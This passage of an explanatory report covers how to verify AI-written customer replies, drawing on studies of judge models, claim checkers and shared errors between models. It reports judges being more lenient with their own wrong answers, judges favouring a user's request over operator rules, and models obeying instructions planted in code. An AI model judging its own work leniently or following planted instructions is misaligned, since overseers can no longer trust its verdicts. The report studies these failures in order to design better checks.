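4. The software scores the new sets and chooses one to revise next, favouring accurate and small sets but also trying some that it has explored less.

After 20 rounds, the system keeps the most accurate set of checks, which contained between one and six in the experiments. By default, a draft has to pass all of them. The checks can also use values that a model extracts from the draft, so a program can test a number that appears in prose, much as the shop already does with the receipt.

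The gains are sometimes large. On a test of complicated function calls, GPT-5.4's checks improved from an F1 score of 30.1 to 85.1. But when Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran the checks on another model's answers, the first and final sets of checks both scored 49.7. On a test of instruction-following, Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks improved on both models' answers, from 29.4 to 81.5 on the original answers and from 25.1 to 79.5 on the other model's. The other model's answers were for the same tasks, so these results don't show how well the checks would work on new ones. To measure that, the shop would need to keep some labelled drafts out of the revision process.

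Some of the reported gains may not be real improvements. F1 here appears, from the figures, to be the average of the scores for good and bad drafts. If so, a program that gives every draft the same verdict scores p/(1 + p), where p is the share of drafts for which that verdict is right. On the AIME maths problems, GPT-4.1 answered 36.7% correctly, so rejecting everything would be right 63.3% of the time and score 38.8. The first sets of checks from three of the five models scored exactly that. On the instruction-following test, the score for GPT-5.4 mini's checks rose from 25.7 to 39.5. Accepting everything would score about 25.8 and rejecting everything 39.5, so the search may have replaced one useless program with another. The shop can avoid this problem by looking at the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

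Revising the checks therefore looks worthwhile when there are enough labelled drafts, mainly because the model revising them then gets examples of false alarms. For six simple rules about dates and amounts, a programmer with a good set of test drafts would probably do just as well.

### How well models judge instruction-following

A model has to check the other four requirements, and recent tests suggest that many models are mediocre at this. Wen and colleagues had people label whether 6,011 responses met each requirement in their instructions, then tested 22 judge models. When models checked responses against a list, the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.909 on requirements that a response met, close to the human 0.923. On violations it scored 0.681, against 0.744 for people. GPT-5.1 scored 0.610 on violations and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.496. Since a verifier is mainly meant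 to find violations, the high scores on met requirements are not very reassuring. Performance also fell as the number of requirements grew.

Wen and colleagues gave the model the whole list in one call. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricEval* that a separate call for each requirement works better. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on requirements the response met and on those it broke, so guessing scores 50%. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before giving its verdict, it scored 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% with a single call. Without reasoning, it scored 75.5% and 63.4%. Separate calls and written reasoning both improved accuracy, but they make the check slower and more expensive.

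Hard cases remain difficult even when checked one at a time. On Pan and colleagues' harder set, GPT-4o scored 56.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7% and GPT-5.1 72.3%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it had an advantage because it was one of two models whose agreement determined the labels. People who checked a sample of labels from the easy and hard sets agreed with 85% of them. All of these models are now fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

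Judge models are sometimes too strict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three of them with expert annotators. The models agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' findings that a response broke a requirement, but they were stricter overall, perhaps because they gave less credit for partly meeting a requirement. A shop that wants fewer false alarms should state what counts as enough. For instance, it could add to the check "Does the message explain the decision?" that one sentence giving the reason is sufficient.

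Conflicting instructions cause a more serious problem. Wen and colleagues looked separately at cases where the operator's instructions often conflicted with the user's and should have taken priority. Of 16 models comparing whole responses, 14 ranked them worse than chance because they tended to prefer the response that obeyed the user. GLM-4.6 scored −0.568, where zero is chance level. Only GPT-5 mini (0.211) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.161) scored above zero.

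The refund case contains this conflict, so a verifier asked which reply is better might well pick the unauthorised approval. The shop can resolve the conflict when it writes the requirements, by including the sign-off rule and leaving out the customer's wish for immediate approval. The verifier then doesn't have to decide whose instruction takes priority. Wen and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since strong models judging from a list did about as well with operator instructions as without them.

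### The verifier's prompt and its verdicts

For each of the four requirements, the shop makes a separate call. The prompt could have this outline:

1. The task: judge whether the draft meets one requirement, without rewriting the draft or following any instruction inside it.
2. The requirement, as a yes-or-no question, with a definition of any vague term and an example of a borderline pass.
3. The trusted material that bears on the requirement, such as the policy.
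4. The draft, clearly marked as text under review.
5. The required output: quotations from the draft and the trusted material, then a short reason, and only then the verdict.

The verdict comes last because Pan and colleagues got better results from reasoning before the decision. It can be "pass", "fail" or "cannot tell". Without the third option, a verifier that lacks the evidence has to guess. The programs can use the same format, which makes it easier to combine their results with the model's. Here are two verdicts on the refund draft, and a third from a different case, in which the customer bought the item in a physical store and the receipt's date is illegible:

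| Requirement | Evidence in the draft | Trusted evidence | Reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message gives the same decision and amount as the other fields | "We have approved your refund of €240" | "decision" and "amount" must match the message | The fields say "approve" and 240 | Pass |
| Statements about the policy agree with it | "You can return items within 60 days" | "Refunds are available within 30 days of purchase" | The draft gives a longer window | Fail |
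| Purchase was no more than 30 days before the request | "decision": "approve" | Order record: none. Receipt date: empty | No purchase date is available | Cannot tell |

If the verifier has to quote its evidence, a program can check part of its work by searching for each quotation in the draft or the policy. If the words aren't there, the program changes the verdict to "cannot tell". This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that the verifier has misunderstood. When the draft fails because it omits something, such as the outcome, it contains nothing to quote, so the verifier should leave the draft's quotation empty and quote the requirement.

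As with the missing verdicts in Sheshanarayana and Goli's study, the software must not treat "cannot tell" as a pass.

### Combining the verdicts

A draft should pass only if every required check passes. Any "fail" makes the draft fail, and if there are no fails, any "cannot tell" makes the result "cannot tell". Viswanathan and colleagues instead weighted each requirement and averaged the scores, which makes sense for ranking responses. But if the shop used an average to decide whether to release a draft, politeness and completeness could make up for an unauthorised €240. The shop could keep weights for matters of style and leave them out of the release decision.

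Requiring every check to pass makes false alarms accumulate. If n independent checks each have a false-alarm rate of f, the share of good drafts that at least one of them rejects is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If ten checks each wrongly fail only 2% of good drafts, and their errors are independent, together they will fail 18.3% of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰). About 165 of the shop's 900 good drafts would fail, compared with 45 in the earlier example, where the verifier as a whole had a false-alarm rate of 5%.

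Checking exact requirements with code greatly reduces false alarms. If the six programs make no false alarms and the four model checks each have a false-alarm rate of 2%, the total rate is 7.8%, or about 70 good drafts. To keep the total at 5%, each of the four model checks would need a rate of about 1.3%. If a model judged all ten requirements, each check would need a rate of about 0.5%. "Cannot tell" results also accumulate. If each of the four model checks returns one for 3% of drafts, about 11% of drafts will have at least one.

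The checks probably aren't independent, especially when the same model runs all of them. An unusual but correct message might fail several at once. The total could range from 2%, if the ten checks always rejected the same good drafts, to 20%, if they never overlapped. The shop should measure the false-alarm rate of the complete list on good drafts instead of relying on the formula.

When a draft has several errors, the verifier can miss one and still reject the draft for another. The list of failures would then be incomplete, so the shop should record misses for each requirement as well as for whole drafts. It should also run all ten checks on every draft, even after one has failed.

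## Checking the draft's claims against trusted documents

In a long reply, the shop's check on policy statements may have to cover a dozen claims. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the draft into claims that make sense on their own. Greetings and apologies drop out.
2. Find the passages in the trusted documents that bear on each claim.
3. Judge whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or don't address it.
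4. Combine the verdicts into one for the whole draft.

In the refund draft, the first step turns "You can return items within 60 days" into "Customers can get a refund within 60 days of purchase". The second step finds the policy's sentence "Refunds are available within 30 days of purchase", which contradicts the claim. A very literal verifier might label the claim "not addressed" because the policy's sentence doesn't explicitly rule out refunds on day 45.

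Both verdicts should make the draft fail, so that disagreement does no harm. If a message promised free return postage and the policy never mentioned postage, the generator would have invented the promise. The two verdicts are still worth recording separately, because the generator can use the document to correct a claim it contradicts, but has to remove a claim the document doesn't address or find support for it elsewhere. "Cannot tell" is for cases where the relevant document is missing.

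Some claims have to be checked against two passages together. Suppose clause 4 of the policy reads "We pay refunds within 5 working days of the request", and clause 9 reads "Refunds above €200 need staff approval, which can add up to 3 working days". A repaired message tells the customer, "If our staff approve the refund, you will have your €240 within 5 working days." Clause 9 makes this wrong, but a search for text about payment times might not return it. A verifier that reads only clause 4 will therefore accept 5 working days and reject the correct figure of 8, which neither clause states.

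### Supported claims that are false

This procedure tests whether a document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Bespoke Labs, a company that develops such checkers, gives the example of Greece, whose capital is Athens today but was Nafplio from 1827 to 1834. A checker given a history of that period should reject the claim that Athens was the capital in 1828. A checker should also reject a true claim that the document doesn't contain. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) notes that the main benchmark for this task labels such claims as unsupported.

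The shop wants that strictness, but it makes the check only as good as the document. If the shop shortened its refund window from 60 to 30 days in March and the verifier still has February's policy, it will pass a draft that says 60 days and fail one that says 30. A better verifier would make the same mistake. The shop has to keep one current copy of the policy, and it should record which version was used for each verdict so that staff can later find the replies checked against an outdated one.

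### MiniCheck, LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth

Two papers from 2024 supplied tests that researchers still use. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) wanted a checker cheap enough to run on every sentence a model writes. They trained small models partly on artificial examples that required combining passages. GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that supported a claim only when read together, then wrote a document containing both. Leaving out one sentence of a pair gave a very similar document that no longer supported the claim.

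To test the result, they built LLM-AggreFact from ten existing datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy. In terms of the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f, counted here over claims instead of drafts, that is

balanced accuracy = 1 − (m + f) / 2

The best MiniCheck model scored 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the test set of about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

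MiniCheck compares a claim with one document at a time and accepts it if any document supports it. That suited the datasets, but the shop shouldn't treat each clause of its policy as a separate document, because MiniCheck could then accept "5 working days" based on clause 4 alone.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models make unsupported statements when they answer from retrieved documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. People marked the unsupported words in nearly 18,000 answers. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the share of answers to questions with at least one marked passage ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 was the strongest of the six models tested, which are listed in *LUMINA* (2025), so these figures are a poor guide to how often today's models make unsupported statements.

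Newer base rates come from an automatic checker. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites October 2026 figures from the company Vectara, which had models summarise documents. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of unsupported content between 6.5% and 19.2%. According to Vectara's own paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, its original leaderboard relies on a detection model, and limitations of existing detectors led it to develop a second method that uses examples labelled by people. Some of the reported errors may be false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of good summaries would report a 5% rate for a model that made no errors.

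RAGTruth has since become the eleventh dataset in LLM-AggreFact and supplies 16,371 of its 29,320 test claims. Researchers still use it separately, as in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The original MiniCheck models have fallen behind. By 15 November 2026, decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. The leader, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5%. Its average is about 78% without RAGTruth, which wasn't in the 2024 version, so the best score has risen only about three points since GPT-4's 75.3%.

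### Decision models and frontier models in 2026

Two studies from late 2026 compared decision models with general frontier models on LLM-AggreFact and reported enough detail to separate misses from false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson tested their own product, GauntletScore, which checks each claim with two decision models and adds a frontier model unless both confidently find the claim supported. It counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. They also tested each of the three models separately on a sample of 2,992 claims, but didn't name the models. In the other study, do Rosario and Atef compared the decision model Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Their employer also sells claim verification.

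| Checker | Study | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | Hobbs and Hinson | 32.2% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | Hobbs and Hinson | 33.4% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model | Hobbs and Hinson | 20.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | Hobbs and Hinson | 22.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| Jev (decision model) | Do Rosario and Atef | 23.2% | 18.2% | 79.3% |
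| GPT-6 Astra | Do Rosario and Atef | 14.1% | 26.6% | 79.6% |

The rows from different studies aren't directly comparable. Hobbs and Hinson averaged the rates over the eleven datasets, while the figures for Jev and Astra pool all 495 claims. Averaging over datasets instead gives 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra.

Within each study, the frontier model's balanced accuracy was close to the decision models', but the decision models accepted more unsupported claims and the frontier model rejected more supported ones. Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, 187 times as much as Jev, which cost about 5 cents. However, Do Rosario and Atef instructed Astra not to write out any reasoning, and in 407 of the 495 calls it did no internal reasoning either. A higher reasoning setting made little difference under the same prompt, so it is still unclear how well Astra checks claims when free to reason at length.

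None of these checkers performs as well as the one assumed for the shop, which misses 20% of bad drafts and rejects 5% of good ones. Its balanced accuracy is 87.5%, well above the leader's average. If every reply made one policy claim, decision model A would pass about 32 of the shop's 100 bad drafts and reject 95 of the 900 good ones. The frontier model from the same study would pass about 21 bad drafts and reject 183 good ones, about four times the 45 that the assumed checker rejects.

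Replies with several claims would do worse. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 10.5% per claim would mean that 43% of good replies with five claims had at least one claim wrongly rejected. The shop's policy is probably easier to check against than most of these documents. Results vary a lot with the material: the leading systems score around 90% on one dataset but only about 60% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by experts. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a checker would do on refund messages.

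### How finely to split a draft

Splitting sentences into smaller facts may not be worth the cost. Tang and colleagues divided claims into individual facts, typically two to four each, and accepted a claim only if the document supported all of them. GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points and the best MiniCheck model's fell by 1.4, while checking took two to four times as much time and money.

Splitting a longer text into sentences looks more useful. One of the datasets, AggreFact-CNN, pairs news articles with multi-sentence summaries that are often right except for one detail. Decision model A, reading each summary whole, caught 21 of the 57 unsupported ones, and GauntletScore caught 33. GauntletScore was right on 15 summaries that model A got wrong, eight of them because it read one sentence at a time. The frontier model did nearly as well as GauntletScore on a sample of the same dataset without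 splitting, so splitting may mainly help weaker checkers.

A sentence taken out of a draft can also lose its meaning. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, had a model read statements from 14 fact-checking datasets without their documents and discard those too unclear to verify. It discarded about 42%, including "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't show what "this" refers to. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite claims from seven datasets so that each stood alone. It changed between 11% and 57% of them, but the checkers' scores didn't improve. They suggest that checkers can often guess the missing context from the document, but expect rewriting to matter when a system has to search for the right document first.

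The shop's verifier will receive the policy, so it can check one sentence of the message at a time, with the rest included for context. If the message contains "You can return items within 30 days. This also applies to sale items", the context lets the verifier interpret "this" without a separate rewriting step.

### Correct inferences that a checker rejects

A faithful message rarely repeats the policy word for word, and strict checkers reject some fair paraphrases. On WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted 71% of the supported claims, while decision model A accepted 88%. Hobbs and Hinson attribute much of the difference to GauntletScore rejecting paraphrases or failing to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing. They analyzed only 30 errors, though, and used AI agents to read them.

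They also report on a rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source. It rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones. Supported claims were much more common in the test, so the rule rejected a similar share of each kind, just under half a per cent. In the shop, a rule like this would catch "60 days", but it could also reject "8 working days", because the 8 is the sum of 5 and 3 and doesn't appear in the source. A program should send such a mismatch to the model to check instead of failing the draft.

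Small checkers struggle most with claims that combine several facts. Seo and colleagues compared a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters against OpenAI's o1, which received nine worked examples in its prompt. On claims from LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck scored 82.0 and o1 scored 85.4, using an average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. On CoverBench, which requires more complex reasoning, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Training data can narrow this gap. Adding 25,200 artificial training examples that required several steps raised another small model's CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0.

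The worked examples also improved nearly every general model tested. The examples in the shop's prompt should include a claim correctly inferred from two clauses and a wrong claim that one clause seems to support.

### Long documents and missing information

Checkers generally do worse on longer documents. Decision model A's balanced accuracy was 80.2% on documents under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more. The mix of datasets also changes with length, so length may not explain the whole drop. Showing the verifier only the passages found by a search shortens the text but may leave out an exception such as clause 9, so the shop should show it the whole policy as long as that fits on a few pages.

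FACTS Grounding tests models on much longer material. Google DeepMind (2024) launched the benchmark with 1,719 examples, in which a model must answer a request using only a supplied document. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, or roughly 24,000 words. Other models judge whether each answer is fully supported. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the second version kept the same test prompts but changed the judge models and the prompt they receive, although Google DeepMind (2025) called it "an extended benchmark".

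To choose the judges, the researchers compared candidates with human ratings of 320 answers, 252 of them fully supported. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 approved about 32% of the unsupported answers and rejected 27% of the supported ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved about 51% and rejected 17%. The researchers chose both models, although approving every answer would have matched the human ratings more often than either did. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the earlier prompt, had the highest raw accuracy of any candidate (80.9%) but approved 58 of the 68 unsupported answers. The researchers based their choice on an average of F1 scores, which penalises such leniency. These models are now old, but a verifier still has the same task, giving a single verdict on a long answer, if nobody splits the draft.

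An answer can also pass every support check by leaving things out. In one FACTS example, a model is given a company's annual report and asked for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. It answers only that the company "faced challenges" that quarter. The report supports this answer, but the answer is useless because it gives no reasons. FACTS therefore also has its judges decide whether an answer sufficiently addresses the request, and counts it as inaccurate if it doesn't.

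The shop's list of requirements already includes answering the customer, but checking for that may not catch a misleading omission. Suppose the message reads "We pay refunds within 5 working days of the request" and never mentions staff approval. The sentence copies clause 4 accurately and answers a question about when the money will arrive. To catch the omission, the verifier has to start from the policy, list the clauses that apply to a €240 refund, and check that the message takes account of each. The shop should limit this check to clauses that change what the customer gets or has to do, or every reply will have to repeat much of the policy.

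### Disputed labels

All these error rates assume that the human labels are right. Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels in 1,749 examples, mostly from the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Four large models judged every example. Where a model disagreed with the label and three further checks found no fault in its reasoning, two of the researchers read the case. They read 344 cases and concluded that 117 (6.7% of the whole set) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous.

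Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth among the models compared. The method finds a wrong label only if a large model disagrees with that label, so it probably favours large models somewhat, and the researchers therefore left the four models out of the ranking. They also warn against applying the 16% to the full datasets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples.

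The corrections were especially large for AggreFact-CNN, where the number of unsupported claims in the sample fell from 47 to 21. Most of the other claims turned out to be supported or debatable. This casts doubt on GauntletScore's best result, which depends on 57 unsupported summaries from the same dataset. Some of the 36 summaries that decision model A "missed" may have been supported.

Many ambiguous cases depend on questions a shop can settle itself, such as whether "about a month" agrees with "30 days". If two staff members label the same drafts separately, their disagreements will show which questions need a rule, and the shop can then add these rules to the verifier's prompt.

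### Checking a vendor's accuracy claim

Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* page advertises "best-in-class accuracy" of 77.4% and introduces the product with a line about "hallucination-free answers". The page explains that the figure comes from the LLM-AggreFact benchmark and that the checker tests whether a supplied document supports a claim. So the figure doesn't measure how often a customer gets a true answer. It is also no longer the highest score, since the company's newer models, nimble-v4 and nimble-v4-max, score 77.8% and 79.5%.

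A balanced accuracy of 77.4% means the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to about 45%. The checker might miss 35% of unsupported claims and wrongly reject 10% of supported ones, or the reverse, and these two checkers would work very differently for the shop. Either way, some unsupported claims would remain in the answers.

Hobbs and Hinson report that GauntletScore's average of 79.51% on the full test is the highest published. Its lead over nimble-v4-max is only 0.06 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about two points wide, so they rightly call the result a tie. They also report that the two decision models were right 98.7% of the time when they settled a claim without the frontier model. That figure covers only the fifth of claims that both models confidently accepted, and about 78% of all test claims were supported to begin with. It is good evidence that the shop could release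 such claims without a further check, but it doesn't measure how many unsupported claims the system would catch.

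## Choosing the second model and measuring its errors

Four of the shop's ten checks need a model. The shop could use the generator itself in a fresh session, a model of similar strength from another company, a stronger model, or a cheaper one. The usual reason to choose a different model is that it makes some different mistakes, but it will also share some of the generator's mistakes and pass them.

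### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Pairs of models that were both wrong agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

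Choosing a second model from another company gives limited protection against shared errors. After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than models from different companies in the first dataset, and 6.6 points more often in the second. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, whoever made them. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

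Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors on a task much like the shop's check on policy statements. Nine models from seven families judged whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry the same information:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time.

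The majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli picked the best judge after seeing the results, which slightly inflates its score. Some of the errors are also debatable, because the label chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct, and a third of the items were the ones people disagreed about most.

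The shop wouldn't take a majority vote. If it used two verifiers, it would hold a draft when either one rejected it. Suppose each has the miss rate of 20% and the false-alarm rate of 5% from the earlier example. With independent errors, both would miss only 4% of bad drafts. With correlated errors, the share that both miss is

m² + φm(1 − m)

The same formula, with f in place of m, gives the share of good drafts that both reject. Using Kohli's correlation for both kinds of error, the results for 1,000 drafts are:

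| Verifiers | Bad drafts passed, of 100 | Good drafts rejected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 45 |
| Two with independent errors | 4 | 88 |
| Two with a correlation of 0.391 | 10 | 71 |

So a second verifier would halve the misses instead of removing four-fifths of them, and it would still add 26 false alarms. The correlation comes from a different task, so the last row is only an illustration. The shop can find its own figure by running both verifiers on the same labelled drafts and counting the bad ones that both pass.

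### Models judging their own answers

Errors overlap most when the generator and the verifier are the same model. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues had six open models answer questions about medical images. Each model then received the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh session, and judged whether the answer was right. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The miss rate (wrong answers accepted) was higher than the false-alarm rate (right answers rejected) in 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset.

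When each of the six models judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them, it was more likely to accept its own. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At the low end of that range, a model that would accept half of another model's wrong answers would accept 70% of its own.

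When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it still gave the same error or a compatible one 79.0% of the time, probably because it misread the image in the same way twice. Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower test. The model identified a visible difference between the proposed answer and a rival, and a fresh session then looked for that difference without seeing either answer. Their full method cut the miss rate by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that relied on answering again.

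The miss rate for refund messages is probably much lower than 71%. That figure came from small models reading difficult images, and miss rates on general images were 22 to 34 points lower. The shop's verifier can also compare the draft with a written policy. But a model that misinterprets clause 9 when generating the draft may well make the same mistake when verifying it.

Text models show the same tendency on narrow yes-or-no requirements. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used requirements that a program could check, so they knew the correct verdicts. They measured how often each of 12 judges passed answers that had failed a requirement, comparing its own answers with those of unrelated models. On instruction-following, 11 of the 12 were more lenient with themselves, but the difference was statistically clear for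 only two. On code, most were clearly more lenient with themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its own failed answers 1.8 times as often as other models' failed answers, and for GPT-5 the ratio was 20.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It caught nearly all of the other models' errors, so even a modest miss rate on its own code produces a large ratio between the two miss rates. A strong model's remaining errors are likely to be hard for any judge to spot, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persisted after they controlled for difficulty. A verifier can therefore be accurate overall and still judge its own drafts poorly.

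Self-preference was slightly stronger when a judge received one requirement at a time. The shop uses separate calls because they are more accurate, so it has another reason not to use the generator as the verifier. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers does not remove the bias. In a test on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, whether or not it could see the names. Showing the names reduced the effect by about 8%. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, so another model from the generator's family is a poor choice of verifier.

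### What a fresh session changes

If the shop does use the same model, it should at least start a new session. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code changes they had just written, and used tests to establish which changes worked. In a new session, a working change was rated above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its work in the next turn of the conversation, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. In another test, some models had obeyed instructions planted in the code they were given. One model was five times as likely to approve the result when it rated the work in the same conversation.

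Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias came mainly from the code appearing in the model's own turn, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the code. This may explain why Song's *Cross-Context Review* found so little benefit from a fresh session. Song planted the errors after the model had written the pieces, and his prompts presented the altered text as something new to review even in the original session. His comparison therefore probably understates how much a fresh session can help a model catch its own errors.

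In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that checked their work with tools but without a fresh session. The agents solved tasks by typing commands into a computer and could run tests on their own solutions. Luo and colleagues used model judges to find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, then recreated that state and scored it with the benchmark's official test.

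The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of runs, but caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. About 90% of the correct solutions passed. When a check reported an error, it was right 92.65% of the time, so a rejection was good evidence that the solution was wrong. Only about half of the solutions that passed (51.52%) were correct.

This last figure depends heavily on the base rate. The averages imply that roughly two-thirds of the first solutions were wrong. If only 10% were wrong, as in the shop's example, the same error rates would mean that about 95% of the drafts that passed were good. But out of 1,000 drafts, the check would still pass about 39 of the 100 bad ones and reject nearly 90 of the 900 good ones, which is much worse than the shop's verifier. Running tests evidently doesn't help much if the agent misunderstood the task and tests for the wrong thing.

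### Song's experiment with outside reviewers

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared same-model and outside reviewers directly. It reused the 30 pieces by Claude Opus 4.6 from *Cross-Context Review*, which comprise ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors in total. Reviewers checked each piece three times under each of ten conditions, for a total of 900 sessions.

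| Reviewer | Original request shown? | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | No | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, original session | Yes | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
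| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, separate sub-agent | Yes | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second review in the original session | Yes | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead over Claude in a fresh session could be due to chance. Among the outside reviewers, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model, found the fewest errors. The best and worst outside results differed by 8.3 points, which suggests that the reviewer's ability matters at least as much as its being a different model, though this difference could also be due to chance.

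One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review, both done without the original request, together matched 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two fresh Claude reviews matched 64 (42.7%), which is 14 percentage points fewer (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

The mixed pair may have done better than two Claude reviews because it included a stronger reviewer, rather than because it mixed models. A single GPT-5.4 review matched 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Song then compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces where he had complete data. The mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair matched 76. This gain of 4.1 percentage points was not significant, with an interval from −2.1 to 10.3.

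Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Claude alone found 21, GPT-5.4 alone found 29, and both found 35. Together they found 56.7% of the planted errors, less than the roughly 64% expected if their misses had been independent. Adding a Gemini 2.5 Pro review raised the total only to 58.0%.

The type of text may also matter. On code, Claude in a fresh session had a higher F1 than any outside reviewer. On the tutorials, all six outside conditions beat all four Claude conditions. The shop's replies are prose, so the tutorial result slightly favours an outside model. However, each category had only ten pieces, and Song didn't test these differences for significance.

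#### Withholding the requirements

Without the original request, F1 rose by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Flash, the two weaker outside models, and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song suggests that a reviewer without the request has to judge the text on its own merits. However, he didn't test these differences for significance, and they partly depend on how he treated failed sessions. If a failed session counts as a review that found nothing, the gain is 2.2 points for Pro and 0.9 each for Flash and GPT-5.4.

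The reviewer still needs the refund policy. It can spot many of the errors Song planted, such as contradictions, from the text alone, but it can't spot a wrong refund window that way.

#### Reviewing again

Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation gave the worst F1 and was the only condition significantly different from a fresh Claude review. The prompt instructed Claude to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before, so its second list may have left out real errors from the first. But even combined, the two reviews matched only 53 errors in the first run, fewer than the 56 that one fresh review found.

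Repeating the review in another fresh session helped somewhat, raising the total from 56 to 64. If the shop reviews a draft twice with the same model, the second review should run in a new session with no record of the first.

#### How far to trust these results

Song, the sole author, used one generator and one reviewer at each level of ability. The 14-point gain comes from the first run, in which both mixed pairs and Claude pairs matched the most errors. Across the runs, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs matched between 30.0% and 42.7%.

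A program matched findings to planted errors, and Song didn't check the results by hand. The program could credit a finding for naming the right line even if the finding described something else. It also compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, the language of all the texts. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews were in English, while most of the other reviews were in Korean. The program may therefore have undercounted Claude's findings and overstated the gain from adding GPT-5.4.

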